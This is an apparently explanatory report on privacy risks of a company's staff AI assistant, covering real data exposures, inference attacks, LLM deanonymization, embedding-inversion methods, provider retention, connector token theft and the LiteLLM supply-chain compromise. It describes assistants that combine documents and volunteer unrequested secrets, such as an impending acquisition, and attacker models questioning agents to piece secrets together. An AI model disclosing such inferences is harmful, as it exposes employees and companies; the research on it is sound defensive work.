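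The flaw allowed changes as well as reads, and Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. An attacker could therefore have rewritten the assistant's instructions for every consultant without touching its code. Storing the prompts separately, where the search function had no permission to change them, would have prevented this even with the injection flaw.

DeepSeek left a log database open to the internet with no password. Wiz, a cloud-security company, found it within minutes of starting to look. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and API keys, and a visitor could run any command on it. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. The entries began on 6 January 2025, and Wiz announced its finding on 29 January (Crouse, 2025, *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History*). The logs therefore covered about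 three weeks at most, but these dates do not establish how long the database had been open.

Vyro AI, which makes image and chat apps, had a similar unprotected log server. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) puts the user logs at 116 GB. The server kept only two to seven days of logs at a time. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, from Today's General Counsel, reports that search engines had indexed the server as early as February 2025, months before the leak became public. A thief who came back every few days could therefore have collected months of logs. The logs also contained tokens that could have let a thief take over users' accounts.

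All three causes were ordinary. Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, said of Lilli that "this wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". The Chat & Ask AI exposure happened because the app's maker had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service for app developers. Digital Watch's *Security flaw reveals AI chat histories at scale* calls this mistake widely documented in mobile apps. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews found an exposed storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, and that nobody has confirmed any malicious access.

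One recent leak at a supplier had a cause specific to language models. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) traces it to a fault in a cache of the model's intermediate calculations, which put other customers' data into 155 responses.

These cases don't show what share of all leaks have ordinary causes. Researchers who scan the internet can find open databases, but not a vector store that shows one department's files to another, because that happens inside a company and may look like normal use. The cases do show that attackers can get very sensitive AI data through mistakes that security teams have known how to prevent for decades. Requiring a login on every database and keeping it off the public internet would have prevented the DeepSeek and Vyro exposures.

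A company can only do this for stores it knows about, and developers' copies are easy to overlook. Vyro's server held logs from its development environment as well as the live apps. Wiz reached DeepSeek's database at two addresses, one of which was named as a development address. McKinsey took Lilli's development environment offline as part of its response. For the staff assistant, the inventory should start with the test servers, where a developer may have loaded real HR records to check that the search worked.

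## What combined data and embeddings reveal

A thief who copies the assistant's index gets every record in it, and may also work out facts that no single record states by combining records. An employee can work out such facts through the chat box, using only documents they are allowed to open. Access rules usually apply to one document at a time, so they do little to prevent this kind of inference.

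### The inference problem

Database researchers call this the inference problem. *NCSC Technical Report*, by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, is a 1996 survey for the US National Computer Security Center (not the British NCSC). It describes authorised users who deduce secret information from the meaning of data they are allowed to see, without breaking any security mechanism. The main threat is an insider with access to part of the system.

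Sometimes the link between two sets of data is what needs protecting. A list of employees and a list of salaries may both be harmless until someone can tell which salary belongs to whom. A database designer can protect the link by restricting access to the table that holds it. In other cases, data becomes sensitive only in quantity. An intelligence agency may leave each entry in its telephone book unclassified but classify the whole book. This kind of rule is harder to enforce because somebody has to decide how many entries together should be classified, and some researchers consider such rules fundamentally unsound.

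The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allowed US officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items, but not just because it was large. The compilation had to reveal an association or relationship that the individual items did not, and that association or relationship had to meet the normal standard for classification.

The UK Government's *Guidance 1.5*, updated in August 2024, covers accumulated data as well as linked data. New information formed by linking may need a higher classification, but officials usually should not raise the classification of the whole dataset, so that people can still share its ordinary parts. Officials can instead put stronger technical controls on the collection, or process the sensitive part on a more secure system. The company has the same choice with its assistant's index. If it classified the whole index at the level of its most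 secret document, an account manager could no longer ask the assistant about a renewal date.

Much of the early research assumed that an attacker would use only facts in the database. Ashby and colleagues point out that real attackers also use common knowledge and what they know about the organisation.

### Names from a few ordinary facts

The best-known demonstration used the public voter register for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which Sweeney (2000) describes buying for twenty dollars in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*. The register listed each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. Many states shared hospital data that had the last three fields but no names, so anyone could match the two. According to *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own AboutMyInfo project, she used this method to find the medical information of William Weld,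 a former governor of Massachusetts.

Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the three fields were probably unique for 87% of Americans. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap without the details of her method, but he suspected that the 1990 tables gave ages by ZIP code only in five-year bands.

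A unique combination identifies someone only if the attacker also has a list with that person's name on it. In 2013 Sweeney's team tried the method on 579 volunteers in a public DNA project who had given all three fields. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that the team named 241 of them (42%). The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

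The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* objects that the famous cases all involved badly prepared data, and that no expert would consider a record anonymous if it included a full birth date and ZIP code. Golle's figures support this. The share of people who were unique fell from 63% to 0.2% when the year of birth replaced the full birth date.

People are easier to identify in a smaller group. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees removed names from its HR records before indexing them but left the birth dates. If those dates were spread evenly over 45 years, about 89% of employees would have a birth date that no colleague shared. Keeping only the birth year would help, but a job title, an office and a starting year may still identify one person.

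### What a language model adds

Sweeney could match two tables because they had three columns in common. An email and a contract share no columns, but a language model can still work out that "our man in Leeds" in the email is the regional director in the contract. An employee can prompt it to make that connection with an ordinary question.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that models could infer a writer's location, income and sex from ordinary text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) showed that they could also identify the writer. The researchers took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were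 right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The researchers also tested a fixed procedure for matching Hacker News accounts to a set of LinkedIn profiles. One model extracted clues from the posts, an embedding search found similar profiles, and a model then compared the best candidates. When set to be right 99% of the time, the system matched 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older method. Search alone matched 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the comparison.

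These users had not hidden their identities, so people who try to stay anonymous would probably be harder to find. The procedure found only 2.8% of users at the same precision on a harder task, matching Reddit users across film forums. Lermen and colleagues think the main change is in cost, because a skilled investigator could use the same clues.

### Three documents and an acquisition

Suppose the company is secretly buying a smaller firm, Marlowe Instruments. An account manager who knows nothing about it may open each of these documents:

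| Document | Why she may read it | What it contains | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | Colleagues can see each other's calendars | The finance director and the head of legal spent 12 March on "Project Heron" with an outside law firm | A loan or a lawsuit |
| Travel claim | The finance office emailed it to her team to check a cost code | The head of legal took a taxi to Marlowe's head office on 12 March | A visit to a supplier |
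| Contract draft | Sales staff can open contracts | From 1 July, a company that has newly joined the group may carry out the customer's repairs | Standard legal wording |

The date and the head of legal connect Project Heron to Marlowe, even though the documents share no reference number. The contract clause suggests the type of deal and when the company expects to complete it.

The account manager asks the assistant what she should know before discussing the customer's renewal. The search returns all three documents, and the model's answer includes a statement that the company appears to be buying Marlowe before July, although she didn't ask about acquisitions. If she then has the assistant write to the customer, the email may include that information.

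Delegated rights do not help, because she is entitled to every document. If Marlowe's shares are publicly traded, she may hold information that she cannot legally trade on. The model could also be wrong, and the customer would then receive a false rumour from a credible source.

She could have worked this out before the company had an assistant, but she had no reason to compare a taxi receipt with a repair clause. The company can prevent this by restricting one of the documents. Without the travel claim, she would know that a project existed but not which firm it concerned. However, somebody on the deal team has to realise in advance that a taxi receipt could help identify the firm.

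### Experiments on combined disclosure

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies accidental leaks of this kind, without an attacker. In one example, an assistant prepares an expense report for the user's manager. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. The assistant then writes in the report that the user may be looking for another job.

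The researchers built 1,000 synthetic tasks. Each task needed information from two to five tools, and each of those tools also held a fragment of a secret that the task did not need. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the secret in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the secret was split between two tools to 93.4% when split among five. A possible reason is that developers train models to give complete, helpful answers.

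These figures show that the models rarely held back a conclusion that nobody had asked for. They do not measure how often such leaks happen at work, because every task was designed to contain a secret. Telling four of the models to include only what the task required lowered their average disclosure rate from 89.4% to 87.1%. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, the same instruction lowered it from 81.4% to 69.8%. Extra training of one model, Qwen3-32B, reduced disclosure from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of tasks.

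A company might instead give HR, travel and sales their own assistants, each with only its own data. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether this protects a secret from someone who questions each assistant in turn. They wrote 119 scenarios in which no single assistant held enough information to reveal the secret. The attacker, another model, received a correct plan of what to ask, so the results are close to a worst case. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of secrets that the assistants protected, and the second is the share of harmless questions that still got a correct answer.

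| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each assistant considers only its own data | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Each assistant estimates what the questioner already knows | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Assistants share their question histories, and any one can veto an answer | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

Sharing histories gave the best balance for two of the three models. Even so, the best result was 62% on a stricter test that required the assistants to both answer a harmless question and protect the matching secret. The shared history is also another store of sensitive data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, identifies combined disclosure as the outcome that controls on individual steps address least.

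An outsider who sees an assistant's web searches may be able to piece together private facts from them. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which needed both private company documents and public web pages. A second model saw only the searches and tried to work out private facts. With the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the researcher, the second model recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. A privacy warning in the prompt reduced this to 25.5%. Training the researcher model only to do the tasks better raised it to 51.8%, partly because the model searched more.

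Training for both accuracy and privacy reduced leakage to 6.5%, and the model completed 58.1% of the tasks, up from 48.7% before any training. It still searched the web, but it named the company in 16.8% of its searches instead of 42.9%. A stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.7, found about twice as much leakage on a sample of 100 tasks (14.3% compared with 7.3%), so the low figure depends partly on which observer is used. However, the observer saw every search for one task in order, while a real search company might see them mixed with other employees' searches.

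### Whether a record exists

The mere existence of a record can be sensitive. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a collection includes a particular document or person. For example, an employee who suspects that a colleague faces disciplinary action might ask the assistant about it and look for details that could only come from a case file.

If the application searches only documents that the employee may open, a restricted file cannot influence the answer. Developers also need to make a refusal look the same as an empty search, because a message that the employee lacks permission to open a colleague's disciplinary file confirms that the file exists.

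### Recovering text from embeddings

Embeddings have to place similar texts close together for search to work, so an attacker trying to recover a text from its embedding can measure whether each guess is closer than the last. Developers sometimes treat an embedding as if it were a one-way hash, which nobody can turn back into the text, but a hash does not allow this gradual guessing. Changing one letter of the text changes its hash completely, so an attacker learns nothing from a guess that is almost correct.

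Morris and colleagues used this property in Vec2Text, a method they published in 2023. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a study that reproduced their work, describes a cycle of guessing and correction:

1. A model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings takes the stolen embedding, *e*, and produces a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker puts the guess through the same embedding program, which gives a second embedding, *ê*.
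3. Another model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, *e* − *ê*, and writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker embeds the new text and repeats the correction, usually until the two embeddings stop getting closer.

In its strongest reported test, Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens long, or roughly 25 English words. Passages in a vector store often run to several hundred tokens, and exact recovery is harder when an embedding of the same size has to represent more text. The attacker also has to know which embedding model the company used and be able to run it. Training Vec2Text takes about five million pairs of texts and embeddings for each embedding model, according to *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025).

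Results on newer commercial programs are lower but still substantial. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the method on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with up to five corrections. Ignoring capitalization, the method exactly recovered 24.5% of general requests and 47.4% of health requests from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For Mistral's program, it recovered 18.5% and 31.6%. Training the models that recover text from the OpenAI program's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics cards.

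The health texts were short questions, not medical records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes trained the attack only once for each program, so another run might give somewhat different figures. Most of the inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose were close in meaning to the original, but the researchers did not measure how often names and amounts were correct. A thief might learn that a letter is a final warning but get the employee's name wrong.

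Later methods need less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* presents an attack on any embedding program that doesn't require separate training for each. *ALGEN* (2025) uses only a few samples to convert stolen embeddings into the attacker's own embedding space, then reconstructs the text from them. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues translate between embedding spaces without any matched samples or access to the original program. This is possible because different programs arrange texts in similar patterns. A company therefore gains little by keeping its choice of embedding program secret.

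Vector stores usually hold the text beside the embedding, so most thieves would not need any of these methods. Inversion matters when a company deletes the text and keeps the embeddings, or sends only embeddings to an outside host because it believes they are anonymous.

### Noise and encryption

The company can add random noise to each embedding before storing it. If the embeddings have length 1 and the noise in each of their numbers has a standard deviation of 0.01, each passage's search score would have a random error of about 0.01, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. Only nearly tied passages would change places, so the search would still work well.

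An attacker who compares guesses with a stolen embedding is doing much the same thing as the search, so the signal that remains after noise is added helps him too. Noise makes Vec2Text less effective, but the zero-shot attack still worked with noise of up to 0.01. More noise would hinder the attacker further, but it would also push relevant passages down the search results, and an employee might get an answer based on the wrong contract.

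Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) says this has no practical effect. Multiplication changes an embedding's length but not its direction, so an attacker can scale the embedding back to length 1 without knowing the secret number.

Ordinary encryption of the stored files does not change the search results, and it protects a stolen backup as long as the thief does not have the key. But the database normally has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them, so encryption does not stop an intruder who logs in to the running database. Some cryptographic methods can compare embeddings while they remain encrypted and keep the ranking almost unchanged. Each search then takes much more computation, which is easier to accept for a small HR index than for 2,000 mailboxes.

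## Data held by model providers and connected services

Encryption protects a request on its way to a hosted model, but the provider has to decrypt the text before the model can process it. Everything the staff assistant puts in the context window therefore reaches another company in readable form.

### What leaves the company

To answer the account manager's question about a renewal date, the application sends the provider the system prompt, her question, the tool descriptions and every passage the search returned, which may include an HR memo that the answer never uses. The provider also has the answer, because its computers produce it. If the model calls a tool, the application usually sends the whole context window again with the result added, so a request that takes ten steps can send the same contract clause ten times.

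A company that uses a hosted embedding model sends every document to the provider when it builds the index, before anyone asks a question. Developers may also upload files to the provider's vector store to avoid running their own.

The provider also collects metadata. OpenAI lets some customers choose the region where it stores their content, but this choice does not cover account details, usage statistics, support requests or the schemas for structured output. A schema lists the fields that an application wants the model to fill in. Anyone who sees a field called "grounds for dismissal" can infer a good deal about the request, even without the employee's name.

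### Storage, staff access and training

Companies often ask a provider only whether it will train models on their data. A provider that does no such training may still keep the data, let its staff read it and have to hand it to a court. A company therefore needs separate answers to four questions:

- Does the provider keep the data, and for how long?
- Can its staff read it?
- Does it train models on it?
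- Could a court, or a later owner of the provider, obtain it?

Writing for the British NCSC in March 2023, David C and Paul J explained in *ChatGPT and large language models* that a model does not learn from a query while answering it, so a secret typed into ChatGPT would not automatically appear in a stranger's chat. But the provider stored the queries and, they wrote, would "almost certainly" use them to develop its service at some point. They warned that stored queries could leak, and that a firm with a different approach to privacy might buy the operator. They also noted that a question can be sensitive because of who asks it, as when a chief executive asks how best to lay off an employee.

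Their expectation about training no longer fits most business use. OpenAI stopped training on data sent through its API, the interface that applications use, on 1 March 2023, two weeks before the post appeared. Customers can still opt in. Storage remains a concern, and retention periods vary by product. Anthropic describes its periods for organizations in *How long do you store my organization's data?* and for consumers in *How long do you store my data?* The table gives the terms in late 2026.

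| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API and business products | Anthropic consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | Up to 30 days in logs that OpenAI keeps to detect abuse; some features also store them for the application | API: up to 30 days. Saved chats: until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set | Can be longer than 30 days, under the customer's control | Not stated separately |
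| Content flagged as breaking the rules | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years, and the classifier's scores up to 7 | Up to 2 years, and the classifier's scores up to 7 |
| Use beyond the service | Training only if the customer opts in | Anonymised research or statistics, if the contract permits | Training if the user allows it, with de-identified data kept for up to 5 years |

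The 30-day figure may not apply to a company that uses more than the basic API. Anthropic keeps data from its enterprise product indefinitely unless the customer sets a retention period. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it stores some transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines for six years by default.

Both providers offer "zero data retention", under which they normally do not store prompts and answers after responding. OpenAI has to approve each customer for it, and it does not cover hosted files, vector stores, saved conversations or fine-tuning. A company could have the setting turned on while OpenAI still stores personnel files that a developer once uploaded to test the search.

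Safety monitoring can limit the availability of zero retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' retention for Mythos-class models, the company's most capable. The rule applies even to customers with zero retention and those who reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. A company that insists on zero retention may therefore be unable to use the strongest models.

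By default, Anthropic staff cannot read conversations kept under its June policy. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in some cases, for example after an automated system flags the content, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI's equivalent for withdrawn customers also allows staff to review flagged content in some cases. These limits are sensible but could work badly for HR. An HR officer who uses the assistant to investigate threats against an employee has to give it the threats. If a classifier mistakes them for misuse, a reviewer at the provider may read one of the company's most sensitive files, and the provider may keep it for two years.

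Consumer terms also apply when an employee pastes a contract into a personal account. If the account's training setting is on, deleting the chat later keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models Anthropic has already trained.

### ChatGPT logs in court

Both providers' terms allow them to keep data longer if the law requires it. A copyright case in New York tested that exception. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their articles.

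In May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that this included temporary chats and the API outputs of paying customers, which OpenAI had deleted after 30 days. OpenAI said at the time that the order did not affect its Enterprise and Edu products or API customers with zero retention. Other API customers had no part in the lawsuit but could no longer rely on the 30-day limit.

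Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed an order on 9 October 2025 that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September (TechRound, 2025). The dispute then turned to whether OpenAI had to hand over logs. OpenAI proposed to search a sample of 20 million conversations and produce only those that involved the plaintiffs. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 (Berg, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, 2026). He also rejected the argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March, Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

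The dispute continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI and accused it of hiding and destroying evidence. AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the allegations are "blatantly false" and that the publishers are trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case.

The 20 million ChatGPT logs that OpenAI was ordered to hand over are consumer conversations without direct identifiers. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* mentions several further privacy safeguards, and handing over the logs this way is far from publishing them. Still, removing names gives limited protection to people who describe their lives at length. Lermen and colleagues showed this by identifying two thirds of a group of forum users from their posts.

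The imaginary company's data is more likely to be disclosed through its own lawsuits. A dismissed employee's lawyer could request the HR officer's conversations with the assistant, whether the provider or the company had stored them.

### The sale of Character.AI

The change of ownership that David C and Paul J had warned about came up in a US bankruptcy court in late 2026. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters for weeks or months, had filed for bankruptcy in October, and its stored chats were among its few remaining valuable assets. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

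Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company set up in November with no listed parent or investors, was the first bidder for Character.AI. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the $10 million contract it signed on 16 November. Character.AI made promises about users' consent and age checks, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after that. The contract also called for a court order that would let the chats move without further consent and protect the buyer from claims over past conversations.

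*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) names the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia who asked the court to protect users' data. They objected that the buyer did not have to honour the existing privacy policy, that users could not delete their data before the transfer, and that nothing prevented a resale.

Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their accounts and chat histories. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The announcement does not mention resale, or deletion of data before the transfer, and makes only a general commitment to high privacy standards.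 The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

A business customer is better protected than these users because it usually has a negotiated contract, but enforcing a contract against a bankrupt supplier is slow and uncertain. A company can protect itself more simply by setting a short retention period while the supplier is still solvent.

### Connectors and the Salesloft Drift thefts

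Connector operators may hold less of a company's data than the model provider does, but they often hold tokens that let them fetch more. When an employee or administrator approves a connector, its operator receives an access token. Many services also issue a refresh token, which the operator can exchange for new access tokens so that the connector keeps working without anyone signing in again. Someone who steals these tokens needs no password and usually faces no second login check, because the person who approved the connector has already completed both steps.

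One operator may store such tokens for hundreds of companies. The best-known theft involved Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant established the following sequence:

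1. Between March and June 2025 an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code from it.
2. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.
3. From 8 to at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for Amazon keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. On 9 August the intruder also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
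4. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Eight days later Google warned that other connections were affected too, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September.

Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, including security companies such as Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. The intruder stole the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases, into which some customers had pasted keys and passwords. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse. Okta, which makes login software, had limited its tokens to certain network addresses, so the intruder's attempt to use a stolen one failed.

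The intruder did not have to trick Drift's chatbot, so better defences against prompt injection would not have helped. Delegated rights would not have helped much either. If each of the hypothetical company's 2,000 employees connects a mailbox to an outside assistant, each token opens only one mailbox, but a thief who copies the operator's token store can open all 2,000.

Okta's restriction is worth copying wherever the connected service supports it. The company can also ask for read-only access, make tokens expire, and remove unused connectors. It should know in advance how to revoke each connector's access, since Drift's customers had to act at short notice.

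Connectors also send data to services that the model provider's terms do not cover. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. OpenAI warns that the operator of an outside MCP server applies its own retention policy to the data it receives, so zero retention at OpenAI does not cover data that the assistant sends to, for example, a travel-booking tool.

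### The LiteLLM compromise

A company may also keep many keys together on its own machines. LiteLLM, an open-source library and gateway, lets an application call models from many providers through one interface, so it needs a key for each provider. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public source of Python software.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a program LiteLLM's developers used to scan software for weaknesses. They had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system fetched it without specifying an approved version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's own account, that the scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the build and could read the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The attackers used those credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly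 to PyPI.

The malicious versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and any keys stored in the machine's settings, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advised anyone who had installed these versions to replace every credential on the machine. Many of those people might not have known they used LiteLLM. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on it, and 88% of them allowed the compromised versions.

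Accounts of the exposure differ. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM also puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours 32 minutes. These figures imply roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so most of the difference in downloads comes from the different durations. The counts don't measure the number of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00 that day, more than five hours after the first upload.

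In August researchers found some of the stolen data. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) describes an archive that the security firm Hudson Rock linked to 2,488 business domains. It held 433,909 files, including 118,829 copies of data from automated build machines. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that 434,000 software pipelines were affected. That figure is suspiciously close to the archive's file count, so the true number of pipelines may be much lower. The estimate of about 2,500 organisations has better support.

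PyPI recommends lock files, which make an installer accept only the exact files that developers approved earlier. It estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version instead. It also suggests a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores anything published in, say, the last three days. Either measure would have kept out both malicious versions, which PyPI withdrew within hours. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so the company needs a way to let those through.

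Someone who steals a model key can run up a large bill and, depending on the key's permissions, may also be able to search files and vector stores that the company keeps in its account with the provider. Giving each application its own key, with only the permissions it needs, would limit what a thief could reach.

### Running the model in-house

A company can avoid using a model provider by downloading a model and running it on its own machines, which changes some risks far more than others.

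| Risk | Effect of running the model in-house |
|---|---|
| The provider stores prompts, reviews them or trains on them | Removed |
| A court orders the provider to keep or produce logs, or a buyer acquires them | Removed, but a court can still demand the company's own logs |
| An intruder breaks into the model's servers | Moves to the company |
| A library or downloaded model contains malicious code | Moves to the company, which has more software to check |
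| A connector's operator loses its tokens | Unchanged if the company still uses outside connectors |
| Injected text reaches the model, or data leaves through its output | Unchanged, or worse if the model resists attacks less well |
| The assistant has too much access, or its index combines too much | Unchanged |

The LiteLLM case shows that the company's own machines are not automatically safer. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were unaffected, while many who installed the library themselves were exposed. The official package for running the gateway in-house was also safe, because its developers had locked every component to a specific version. Exposure depended on how carefully somebody controlled updates, and a small team may do this less well than a specialist supplier.

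In 2023, David C and Paul J expected self-hosting to be "highly expensive". A company can now download a capable model instead of paying to train one, but it still has to buy or rent enough hardware for its busiest hour, and that hardware may sit idle at night. It also needs people who can install updates, investigate failures and test each new model.

The strongest models are generally available only from their makers, so a self-hosted model may be somewhat less capable. It may also be somewhat less secure. In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's small test, the only model that still followed a hidden instruction despite a rule against it was downloadable, though another downloadable model did not. The company would have to test the model it plans to use.

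A company can use a model through the cloud platform that already stores its data. With Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained prompts stay with the cloud provider, so no new party holds the data, although the cloud provider's staff and the courts may still reach it. The company can also run only the embedding program on its own machines, which takes much less computing power than running a large model. It could then index its email, HR records and contracts there, and send the provider only the passages that a search returns.

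## Applying data minimisation at each stage

Data minimisation means collecting, using and keeping only the data that a stated purpose needs. It protects data in every part of the application, because even an intruder who gets past the login and the encryption cannot take a record that the system does not hold. Similarly, a model provider that receives only the passages a search returns cannot lose the company's other documents or hand them to a court.

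### The legal duty and the official controls

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes minimisation a duty for anyone who handles personal data. Article 5(1)(c) requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what its purpose needs. Article 5(1)(e) limits how long an organisation may keep data that identifies people. Article 25 requires organisations to build these principles into their systems, with default settings that restrict how much data a system collects, how it uses the data, how long it keeps it and who can access it. Because the data must be adequate, an assistant that gives employees the wrong leave balance because it lacks a necessary field may also breach Article 5.

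These articles had still not been amended in early December 2026. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data, which the Commission proposed to narrow, and to add standards for pseudonymisation.

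The UK has its own version of the GDPR with matching articles, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces. The ICO's *Disposal and deletion* connects minimisation to security by warning that keeping electronic records too long may breach Articles 5(1)(f) and 32, which cover data security, as well as Article 5(1)(e).

According to the UK government guide *designing your connected place to protect its data*, the British NCSC's *Protecting Bulk Personal Data* sets out 15 good-practice measures for digital services. An assistant's index and logs can easily become bulk personal data, even if nobody planned them as a database. SP 800-53, the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more exact. Under SI-12(1), an organisation lists the elements of personal information it may process, and under AU-3(3) it does the same for audit logs. SI-12(2)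 covers test and training data, and SI-12(3) covers disposal. AC-6, on least privilege, also protects contract prices, which data protection law usually does not cover.

Regulators leave most of the engineering to the company. The ICO's general advice is to review data periodically, delete what is no longer needed, and take particular care with special categories such as health data. The ICO's *Data minimisation*, part of a toolkit for children's services, is more practical. It recommends mapping how data flows through a service and pseudonymising or anonymising any data an AI system still needs to stay accurate. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 gives specific guidance on trained models, including when a model counts as anonymous. None of these documents specifies how many passages an assistant may retrieve or which fields belong in a prompt.

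### A question about leave

Suppose an employee asks the assistant how many days of leave she has left and when she has to use them. The assistant needs only two fields from her HR record, her remaining balance and the end date of the leave year. The record has 60 fields, including her address, bank account, salary, sickness absences and warnings. A developer in a hurry gives the model a tool that returns the whole record, because one tool can then serve every HR question.

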